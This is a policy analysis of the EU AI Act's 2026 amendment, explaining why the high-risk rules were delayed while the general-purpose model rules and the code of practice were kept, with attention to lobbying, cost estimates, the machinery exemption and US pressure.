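When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the code of practice for general-purpose models had been public for four months, and most of the leading Western developers had signed it. Providers of high-risk systems had nothing similar. The finished code might explain why the Commission left the model rules unchanged, including the dates it could easily have moved.

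### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act required a code by 2 May 2025 but said little about how to write one. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) points out that EU law has no general rules for drafting such codes, which left much to the Commission's discretion. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported that they began in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) cites a Commission count of nearly 1,400 participants in the first round alone.

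Model providers also had their own meetings with the drafters. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, counts more than ten such workshops. (Campos founded SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety policies.)

The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second in December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. A third followed in March 2025. A main dispute was over which risks every provider of a systemic-risk model should have to examine. The first draft listed six. The second separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional" ones, such as risks to fundamental rights, and the third made the additional ones sound even more optional. Critics objected that the AI Act does not rank systemic risks.

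The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final version has ten.

The experts missed the May deadline amid heavy lobbying and criticism from several sides, including a call from the US mission to the EU to withdraw the code, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the model rules began to apply. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment that the code was adequate.

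### What a signatory promises

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all model providers. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A signatory commits to writing a safety framework, which describes how it will judge and reduce the risks of its models. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards and protects the model against theft. Campos lists four risks that every signatory must examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory also determines whether any other risks from its model are systemic.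 It reports serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days if the model contributed to a death.

The most consequential commitment concerns the decision to release a model. Suppose the laboratory with the model above the 10^25 threshold is worried about biological weapons. It must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain which levels it considers acceptable. One level might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The laboratory then tests the model and allows a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the risk is not acceptable, the laboratory must not release the model. It has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, and repeat the assessment.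 By the time the model goes on sale, the laboratory must normally have given the AI Office a report justifying its decision.

The laboratory sets these levels itself, so it has considerable freedom in deciding what counts as too dangerous. Signatories also get less legal protection than the effort might suggest. The chapter's text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

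### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April, but no large provider had left in between. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Anthropic said the code builds on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models. Google signed with less enthusiasm, in the hope that Europeans would get access to good AI tools, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI (Stieffatre, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*).

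xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI therefore accepted the chapter written for the most heavily regulated models and rejected the two that apply to everyone.

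Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta still has to obey the model rules, and the European Commission expects companies that don't sign to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

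### Sunk cost, lock-in and settlement

People who say that the code protected the model rules may be making any of three easily confused arguments. The arguments concern different people and need different evidence.

The sunk-cost argument is that Commission officials kept the model rules because they did not want to waste the work that had gone into the code. A sunk cost is time or money that has already been spent and can't be recovered, and strictly speaking it should not affect a decision about the future. Good evidence for the argument would be internal papers or testimony in which officials gave that work as a reason, especially if they also doubted that the rules were worth keeping.

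The Commission publicly made a different case for the code. When Virkkunen, its digital chief, invited companies to sign, she said that stakeholders had helped design the code and that it suited their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The logic is also flawed, because postponing the model rules would not have destroyed the code, which could have waited for the new date. Postponing only the fines would have affected it even less, because signatories would still have had duties.

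The lock-in argument is that once a laboratory has hired evaluators, written a safety framework and set up incident reporting, it gains less from weaker rules and may prefer that competitors bear the same costs. Supporting this would require evidence that companies changed their practices because of the code and then asked legislators to leave the rules alone.

There is some evidence of the first step. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with the companies' own safety frameworks. The xAI framework is dated 20 August 2025 and Google DeepMind's 22 September, both after the code was published. However, OpenAI's version dates from April and Anthropic's from May, before the code was final, and Meta, which did not sign the code, updated its framework four days after the code was published. The dates are consistent with lock-in for some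 companies but cannot show that the code caused the changes.

Anthropic's reason for signing complicates the argument further. If the code resembles what a company already does, the company has little to gain from removing it, but only because complying took little extra work. Campos, however, thinks the code goes well beyond normal practice in several respects. Companies had been choosing for themselves which risks to test for, and rarely published the scenarios they were worried about. Campos also expected protection against insider theft to be so demanding that companies might not have it ready by mid-2026.

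In August 2025, Campos roughly guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. If that is right, companies still had much of the spending ahead of them in November 2025 and could have saved money through a delay. Lock-in was therefore weak when the Commission made its choice and grew stronger while Parliament and the Council negotiated.

Laws elsewhere also reduced what companies could gain from a delay in the EU. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample safety framework to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models. A laboratory covered by both laws would still have had to write a safety framework if the EU had paused its rules.

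The settlement argument is that the code ended the political fight over the model rules by making them tolerable enough to their opponents. If so, opponents should have complained less once they saw the final text, and those who had wanted stricter rules should have accepted it too.

Once the Commission had published the code in the summer of 2025, neither Poland's deputy digital minister nor the chief executives who wrote in July could argue for a pause on the ground that the code was missing. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the earlier text had.

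Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, was among the members who complained in March that drafts of the code were weakening the law. In July, he and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, called the final code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

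The settlement was incomplete. Meta did not sign, and Marcelin and Apraxine note that some technology companies' representatives still thought the code exceeded the law. In the 2026 lobbying paper, at least one opponent still asked for the whole framework to be paused. But a settlement can hold without everyone's agreement if the remaining opponents are too few or too weak to force a change.

### Draghi asks for a pause on one stage only

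On 16 September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the delay, Mario Draghi gave a speech in Brussels that took much the same position on the two sets of rules as the Commission later did. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, was speaking at a conference marking the first anniversary of his report on Europe's competitiveness. The 2024 report had become a reference point for the Commission's economic agenda.

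In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty. He said the first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications, and that codes of practice signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, had "clarified responsibilities". He said the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, had to be proportionate and support innovation. He wanted to pause it "until we better understand the drawbacks".

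In his speech, Draghi asked for a pause only on the high-risk stage of the EU's AI rules, but *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, by Kroet and Genovese, presented the speech as a call to pause the rules in general.

The speech is good evidence that the code was settled, because Draghi was not inclined to defend digital regulation. He demanded a "radical simplification" of the EU's data protection law, which he blamed for raising the cost of data and slowing the training of AI models. He could have attacked the code on similar grounds, since it also affects how companies collect training data. Markeviciute (2025), in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, noted that he did not examine this effect and said only that codes had clarified responsibilities. If a prominent critic of European overregulation had no complaint about the code, the Commission had less reason to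 expect trouble over it.

Draghi had no vote on the law. His speech may have strengthened the Commission's case for treating the two sets of rules differently, but he can't have given it the idea, because its internal discussions had reportedly concerned only the high-risk rules since at least June.

Draghi also had reservations about the model rules. Right after asking for the pause, he called for authorities to enforce the law through "ex post assessment", looking at what models can do in practice and which risks have appeared. The code instead requires our laboratory to assess its model before release and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable, even if the model has not yet harmed anyone. Taken literally, Draghi's suggestion would have required changes to the model rules as well. The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules as he had asked but left the duty to assess models before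 release unchanged.

Draghi's reason for the pause also differed from the Commission's. The Commission pointed to missing standards, while he wanted to learn more about the drawbacks of the rules themselves, so finished standards would not necessarily have met his concern.

### The Commission tests the code before asking for standards

Nine days before the Commission proposed the delay, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was in no hurry to obtain technical standards for general-purpose models. It wanted to see first how the code worked in practice. Companies might therefore have no legal certainty until at least 2030, according to Bertuzzi.

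Because the code carries no presumption of conformity, a laboratory could spend heavily on the tests the code describes and the AI Office could still find them inadequate. Bertuzzi adds that advances in technology and changes to the law could make the eventual standards less relevant.

The Commission's choice makes some sense because methods for testing advanced models change quickly, and a standard written in 2025 might have locked in methods that engineers would soon abandon. The code is easier to revise. Its drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

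This decision also gave the Commission a reason to keep the model rules that did not depend on the work already done. The Commission still hoped to gain experience from the code, but it could learn little unless companies were using it, and they would have had less reason to use it if their duties had stopped.

The decision also made it harder to apply the same reasoning to both sets of rules. The Commission justified the high-risk delay by pointing to the late standards. If the model rules had also had to wait for standards, those rules might not have applied until 2030 or later. The Commission could avoid that delay only by treating the code as good enough for models, at least temporarily.

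### Work on high-risk standards did not save the high-risk dates

The delay of the high-risk rules counts against the sunk-cost argument. Standards bodies had been working on those rules since 2023, longer than the experts had worked on the code, and the Commission had spent time on high-risk guidelines. If past effort protected rules from delay, the high-risk rules should have had at least as much protection.

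Effort alone cannot explain the outcome, so the objection is correct on that point. But it doesn't show that officials were indifferent to wasted work, because the delay gave the standards bodies time to finish theirs. Postponement would have preserved the work on the code of practice too, so a wish to avoid waste cannot explain why the Commission postponed one set of rules and kept the other.

The objection weakens the settlement argument much less, because that argument depends on a finished document that companies are willing to sign. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also identifies the late standards as a key factor in the high-risk delay. By November the tool for models existed but almost none of the tools for high-risk systems did, so the Polish deputy minister's idea of making each set of rules wait for its own tools would have produced roughly the result the EU chose.

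The experts finished sooner partly because their task was easier. Thirteen people controlled the text of the code and could settle disagreements themselves, while the standards committee had to seek consensus. The code's safety chapter was also meant for only a handful of large developers, but the high-risk standards had to work for companies as different as CV-screening firms and medical device manufacturers.

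Model providers had a finished code because the AI Act had given the two sets of rules different tools, and the one for models was quicker to produce. The Commission could have tried something similar for high-risk systems by publishing its guidelines on time, but they would have had to cover many more products and would not have had company signatures.

### Whether lobbying had already softened the code

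Another objection is that the code survived because industry had already weakened it. If so, companies had little reason to fight the model rules in 2026, because they had won their concessions the year before.

Critics made this charge throughout the drafting. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported a March 2025 letter to Virkkunen in which Benifei and other members of Parliament wrote that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law on systemic risk. In April, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had structural advantages in the process. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

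The day before the code was published, members of Parliament from several parties protested against late changes, including the removal of public transparency (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code.

The changes in the text partly support the critics. Torchio and Goodger compared the four drafts and found significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. The experts removed the protections for whistleblowers. The final text mentions telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them only as examples of a healthy risk culture. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Benifei, who accepted the result, also said providers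 had obtained important concessions, according to IAPP.

The code kept other demanding provisions. Signatories must generally let outside experts evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must also hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Campos, whose organisation regularly criticises companies' safety policies, considered the code a major success. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that lobbying had not removed everything a large developer might dislike.

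The concessions are consistent with the settlement argument, because opponents rarely settle without getting something in return, but they change what it implies about the model rules. Clarity was the deciding factor if companies accepted the rules because a finished code showed them how to comply. If they accepted them because the code required less than lawmakers had intended, the rules stayed in law but the code weakened them somewhat. Google's praise for the final version and the changes found by Torchio and Goodger suggest that concessions played a part.

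The code also gave companies a way to seek further changes without reopening the AI Act. Signatories discuss its application in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, and a review is due by 2027. The code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, and urged the Commission to use its existing powers to keep the systemic-risk duties focused on the most advanced models. The CV-screening firm had no comparable route, because only Parliament and the Council could change the date its duties began.

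## The model rules burden a few mostly American firms, the high-risk rules burden European industry

Thousands of companies across the EU wanted the same delay as the CV-screening firm, which could not have changed its deadline alone. Perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American, were in the same position as the laboratory training a model above the 10^25 threshold. On this explanation, governments and members of Parliament helped the employers they answer to at home and saw little reason to spend effort on rules that mainly affect firms such as OpenAI and Google.

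### A dozen developers

The European Commission says in its FAQ that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk. The code of practice was written with 5 to 15 companies in mind.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers made four, Mistral in France made two, and one came from Saudi Arabia. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, together made 19.

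These numbers are approximate. Many developers do not publish how much computation they used, so Epoch often estimated it from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. It listed another 22 models that might be above the threshold. It also counted models regardless of where they are sold, while the EU's rules cover only those on the EU market. But the American share is so large that these errors are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

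The group will probably grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies may rise more slowly, because one developer can release many models and the Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

The basic duties also apply to smaller European developers, so the contrast between a few American firms and European industry is sharpest for the systemic-risk duties.

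### Thousands of firms, and the governments themselves

Nobody has counted the providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal for the delay, contains an estimate built from one statistic and two assumptions. The EU has about 1.65 million enterprises with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them use AI, which gives 222,750. The Commission assumed that a third of these also develop AI and that 10% of the developers make something potentially high-risk:

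222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.10 = 7,425 companies

It also assumed that up to a fifth of these could use the exemption for systems without significant risk, which would leave 5,940. The 10% is the midpoint of a range of 5% to 15% from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. At the ends of that range, the estimate of 7,425 becomes about 3,700 or 11,100. The calculation leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees and all organisations that only use high-risk systems, such as the employer that buys the CV tool.

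Even the lowest figure is hundreds of times the number of companies with systemic-risk models. The firms are also spread across the economy. Annex I covers manufacturers of machinery, medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex III covers banks that use AI to judge whether a customer can repay a loan. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were relieved by the postponement.

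The high-risk rules also affect public bodies. Police forces, schools and benefits offices may use systems listed in Annex III, so the governments voting in the Council were partly deciding when their own administrations would have to comply. In the Commission's consultations, public authorities and businesses of all sizes named the high-risk timetable as their main concern. Consumer associations, other campaign groups and some standards bodies wanted the work to continue without slowing down.

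The European Commission was open about wanting to help European manufacturers. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) says that wider use of real-world testing would benefit "European key industries such as the automotive industry".

However, the high-risk rules are less concentrated on companies from one region than the model rules are. American companies also sell recruitment software and medical devices in Europe, and the delay gives them as much extra time as it gives their European competitors.

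### What the Commission expected companies to save

The Commission's cost figures start from the 2021 impact assessment, which put the maximum cost of the high-risk rules at about EUR 10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures. Some systems would cost another EUR 3,000 to EUR 7,500 to verify. The assessment estimated that all providers together would spend EUR 100 million to EUR 500 million a year on compliance and about EUR 100 million on verification.

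Those figures depend on technical standards being available. To estimate costs without them, the Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the law early. It concluded that costs would be 34% higher on average, raising the CV firm's from EUR 10,000 to EUR 13,400. Across all providers, the extra cost would be EUR 68 million to EUR 204 million a year, which the Commission counted as the saving from the delay.

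| Proposed change | The Commission's calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the high-risk rules | 34% of EUR 200–600 million | EUR 68–204 million |
| No binding duty on staff knowledge of AI | 222,750 companies × EUR 1,000 | EUR 222.75 million |
| AI Office supervises more systems | 62 fewer public posts × EUR 60,000 | EUR 3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × EUR 2,000 | EUR 2.5 million |
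| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × EUR 100 | EUR 148,500 |

The 34% is based on very few answers. The survey had 44 respondents, but the percentages reported for this question (20%, 13.33% and 26.67%) are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered it. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Counting each answer as the middle of its band, the highest band as 80%, and a missing figure as no increase gives an average of exactly 34%. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between EUR 113 million and EUR 340 million.

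Another line seems to contain a mistake. The Commission said that the EU has 38,000 relevant mid-sized companies, that 41% of companies of this size use AI, that a third of those users also develop it, and that 10% of those developers are affected. That makes about 520 companies, but the table uses 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41% is left out. The sum involved is small, but the apparent mistake suggests that nobody checked these estimates very closely.

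The delay saves each of 7,425 companies between EUR 9,000 and EUR 27,000 a year on average. That is useful to a small software firm but trivial to a large manufacturer. Removing the duty to train staff, a separate change, produced the largest single saving at both the low and high ends of the range.

The Commission listed no saving from relaxing the model rules, because it did not propose to relax them. It also had no earlier estimate, because the 2021 assessment predates the chapter on models. A minister who wanted to show voters a benefit from simplification could cite a figure in euros for the high-risk delay, but not for a pause on the model rules.

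### The dispute over machinery

During the negotiations, some governments and parties tried to exempt whole groups of products from the AI Act's direct requirements. This was the clearest case of European industry gaining more than a delay.

Annex I, the list of product-safety laws, has two sections. For products in Section A, which originally included machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly, in addition to the product's own safety law. The requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under that sector's law. A manufacturer whose product moved from Section A to Section B would follow one set of rules instead of two, and those rules might not yet cover AI.

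Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, give an example of the kind of product at stake, a forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, but the system does not recognise a person and the truck keeps moving. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's requirements on data and logs are meant to make such a failure less likely and easier to investigate.

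Manufacturers complained mainly about having to satisfy two laws at once. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) said they struggled more with the AI Act's overlap with the laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services than with the Act itself. The first recommendation in *Digital simplification package* (2025), a paper by the European digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was to move the AI requirements into such laws.

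Ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, then asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Three groups in Parliament, together close to a majority, wanted to go further. The centre-right European People's Party favoured lighter rules for all industrial sectors. The liberal group Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to each other, and the European Conservatives and Reformers wanted fewer duties on systems unrelated to safety.

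Denmark, Slovenia and Spain organised the resistance. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, their joint paper, opposed both moving products into Section B and a proposed clause that would treat the AI Act as satisfied wherever a sector's own law had "the same objectives". Spain had also signed the other paper. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want a clearer boundary between two laws and still want both to apply.

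The three governments argued that the machinery law and the AI Act demand very different things of manufacturers, even though both aim at safe products. They compared the quality management each law requires. The machinery law does not mention the management of training data, which the AI Act makes a central part of the quality management system. The machinery law requires a register of complaints and immediate corrective action, and the AI Act adds monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

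They also used the Commission's own reasoning about late standards to argue against the exemption. The standards are meant to work across all sectors, so that a company can show compliance once. If each sector got its own AI rules, the standards bodies would have to start again for each one, and the delays would multiply. The governments proposed joint guidelines, a single application and assessment procedure, and narrow amendments where someone had shown that two duties were duplicates.

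According to the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, Parliament settled its position on 26 March 2026 and began talks with the Council the same day, with the last meeting planned for 28 April. The talks ran over, and the two sides reached a deal at four in the morning on 7 May. Markeviciute wrote in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* that exemptions for machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft had been the most debated topic of the preceding weeks.

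Germany, one of the ten governments, had an interest because it has the EU's largest machine-building industry. Its conduct in the final talks is less clear. Some member states complained that Germany had not cooperated in time and that the result suffered, according to Markeviciute, who did not name them. The complaint comes from rivals in a negotiation, so it is weak evidence about who was to blame, but it suggests that other governments saw Germany as central to the dispute.

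The legislators removed only one of the five product groups, machinery, from the direct requirements. For the other four, the Commission is supposed to deal with overlaps later through implementing acts, the detailed rules it adopts to apply a law. Markeviciute called this far more modest than expected and warned that such acts often arrive long after the problem arises. By contrast, Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, presented the deal as weakening the rules for industry's benefit.

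This leaves the forklift manufacturer with a gap that may last until August 2028, the Commission's deadline for adding AI safeguards to the machinery law. The manufacturer can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

The dispute is evidence that European manufacturers had influence, because the Commission had not proposed the exemption and late standards do not explain it. It is weaker evidence that they caused the delay, which the Commission had proposed for every high-risk system before the dispute was settled. The sensitive uses in Annex III also got a longer postponement than AI in regulated products, and one would expect the reverse if manufacturers had determined the timetable.

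### Why the few should have won

The EU's choice also doesn't fit the best-known accounts of lobbying, which predict that a small group of companies with a lot to lose will defeat a large group in which each has little to lose. On that basis, the model developers should have gotten relief first.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that if legislators relax a rule, every company under it benefits, including those that did nothing to bring the change about. Each company is therefore tempted to let others pay for the campaign, and will pay for one alone only if its own gain exceeds the whole cost.

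A group of firms with less at stake overall can have the stronger reason to lobby if each firm has more at stake. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs EUR 1 million. The CV firm gains at most about EUR 27,000 a year from the high-risk delay, so it would never pay for the campaign alone, even though all providers together gain up to EUR 204 million. Now suppose, for illustration, that a pause on the model rules would save each of 12 developers EUR 5 million. They would save only EUR 60 million in total, but any one of them could pay for the entire campaign and still come out EUR 4 million ahead.

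The political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered who benefits from a rule. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he described rules that impose costs on a few companies and spread the benefits over the whole public. The companies fight hard and most of the public barely notices, so such rules tend to need a determined politician or campaigner to pass them, and they stay vulnerable afterwards. The duties for systemic-risk models fit this description well. The high-risk rules spread both costs and benefits across large groups, and Wilson expected the pressure in such cases to be less one-sided.

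So the small number of model providers cannot by itself explain why they got no relief. Taken alone, it points the other way.

### What the few lacked

Olson also explained how large groups sometimes succeed in lobbying. Companies join trade associations for other reasons, such as training, legal advice or contacts, and the association can then lobby with money it already has. Machine builders and banks had such associations long before the AI Act. The CV firm did not need to organise anyone for its EUR 27,000, because larger and better organised industries wanted the same date moved.

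The model developers organised too, and won concessions in the code of practice. Technical knowledge and a few well-prepared lawyers mattered a great deal in the drafting.

Amending the AI Act, by contrast, took votes. A change needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a majority of members of Parliament, who are elected in the same 27 countries. A company gains influence over these votes when governments fear for jobs, tax revenue or an industry they are proud of. Google and OpenAI have European offices and many European customers, but their headquarters and the core of their workforce are in the United States. A minister who defended the forklift manufacturer could point to a factory at home, but few ministers could make a similar case for a model developer.

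National industry associations had more reason to speak for manufacturers and software firms than for the developers of the largest models, but the developers had some support too. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, proposed regularly revising the thresholds for systemic risk and adding a grace period for the code of practice. DIGITALEUROPE's members include large American technology companies. Associations were willing to ask for adjustments, but this was weaker support than having a government prepared to hold up a deal on the developers' behalf.

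Many European companies also benefit from the model rules. The CV firm would find its own high-risk duties harder to meet without the information that the laboratory must give it about the model. Pausing the model rules would have helped a dozen large developers but somewhat hurt the thousands of smaller companies that build on their models. Wilson's picture of a passive public therefore only partly fits the model rules, because some beneficiaries are businesses with an interest in keeping them.

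These additions make the explanation plausible but hard to refute. If small groups win except when they lack political allies, almost any outcome fits, because one can decide afterwards who had allies. A fairer test is the case of a model developer that did have a European government's support.

### Mistral, the European exception

Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch's list, with two models. Mistral Large took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and Mistral Large 2 an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The first estimate is barely above the threshold, so the true figure could easily be below it.

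The French government once fought hard against rules for models. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the original AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, in place of binding rules for foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. Mistral, founded in Paris earlier that year, also opposed binding rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company.

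The proposal made the rules for models one of the last open questions in the law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) named two remaining issues, which were how to handle these models and the risk that the AI Act would clash with sector laws. France and its allies did not get their way on the models. On 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed to make the duties binding and to reserve the heaviest for models with "systemic risk". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces the origins of that concept. But the episode showed that governments would contest model rules when the rules affected their own companies. It supports the idea that American developers were at a disadvantage in 2026 because they had no such backing.

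Later events fit this account less well. The chief executive of Mistral and the head of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models, both signed the July 2025 letter asking for a pause. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, organised the campaign, according to The Decoder (2025). Mistral signed the code of practice within weeks of the letter.

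In the 2026 negotiations, France joined the ten governments whose request concerned machinery law and deadlines for industry. There it focused on the second of the two sticking points from 2023, the clash with sector laws. Manufacturers won some concessions on that point, but the rules for models, which were the first sticking point, did not change.

France could have tried to help Mistral without another fight over whether to regulate models. Both Mistral models on Epoch's list came out in 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to make them comply, and a later deadline for older models would have given it more time. The legislators widened the gentler limits on fines for makers of high-risk systems, and they could have extended those limits to smaller model developers too. The amendment includes neither change.

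In 2023 France was willing to risk the whole law over the rules for models. By 2026 those rules were already in force, and Mistral had a finished code and had signed it. These changes explain France's different priorities better than the nationality of the companies does. Mistral's small size may seem to explain them too, since France also has carmakers, banks and aircraft manufacturers, and a government with limited bargaining power would use it for them first. That would be consistent with the argument about whose companies the rules burden, which is about jobs and votes as much as nationality. But Mistral was no larger in 2023, so its size doesn't explain why France's priorities changed.

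## European sovereignty and pressure from the United States

While the Commission was deciding which parts of the AI Act to delay, the US government was attacking European technology law in letters, speeches and tariff threats. This pressure is the starting point for two opposite explanations of the Commission's decision.

One explanation is that the EU kept its rules for the most capable models because they bound mostly American companies and had become a mark of European independence, so weakening them would have looked like giving in to the United States. Another is that Washington and American technology companies pushed the EU into its whole simplification package, including the high-risk delay. Both could be partly true, because the EU may have given in on the high-risk rules but not on the model rules.

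### Washington's objections to the code of practice

American business objected to the code before Donald Trump returned to office. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that the draft could "disproportionately burden U.S. companies" and went beyond the AI Act.

Within weeks of taking office, the new administration began defending American technology companies against European regulation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that European countries would make a "terrible mistake" by increasing pressure on these companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The same month Meta's Joel Kaplan said that the administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure it understood the company's experience in Europe.

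In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the code. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that the mission called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole, and offered to have American experts explain the objections. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

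The letter is not public, and reports differ on what the mission demanded. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the mission opposed adopting the code in its current form, which leaves room for a revised version. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the mission insisted on withdrawal. Under either account, the letter is the clearest case of the US government objecting specifically to the EU's requirements for models.

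The Commission still published the code in July, after the drafters had made concessions. Some of these may have been a response to the US government, but the companies had lobbied for changes too, and the final text doesn't show whose objections led to the concessions. The companies did not join their government in opposing the code outright. In May an AI Office official said that their attitude to the code did not seem to have changed since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*), and most of the large American developers later signed it.

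### Tariff threats and talks with the Trump administration

On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. His post, quoted in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (Butler, 2025), targeted digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations. The last two correspond to the EU's platform laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content online, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. Trump did not name the AI Act, but he also put all countries with digital "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" on notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*, and that wording is broad enough to include it.

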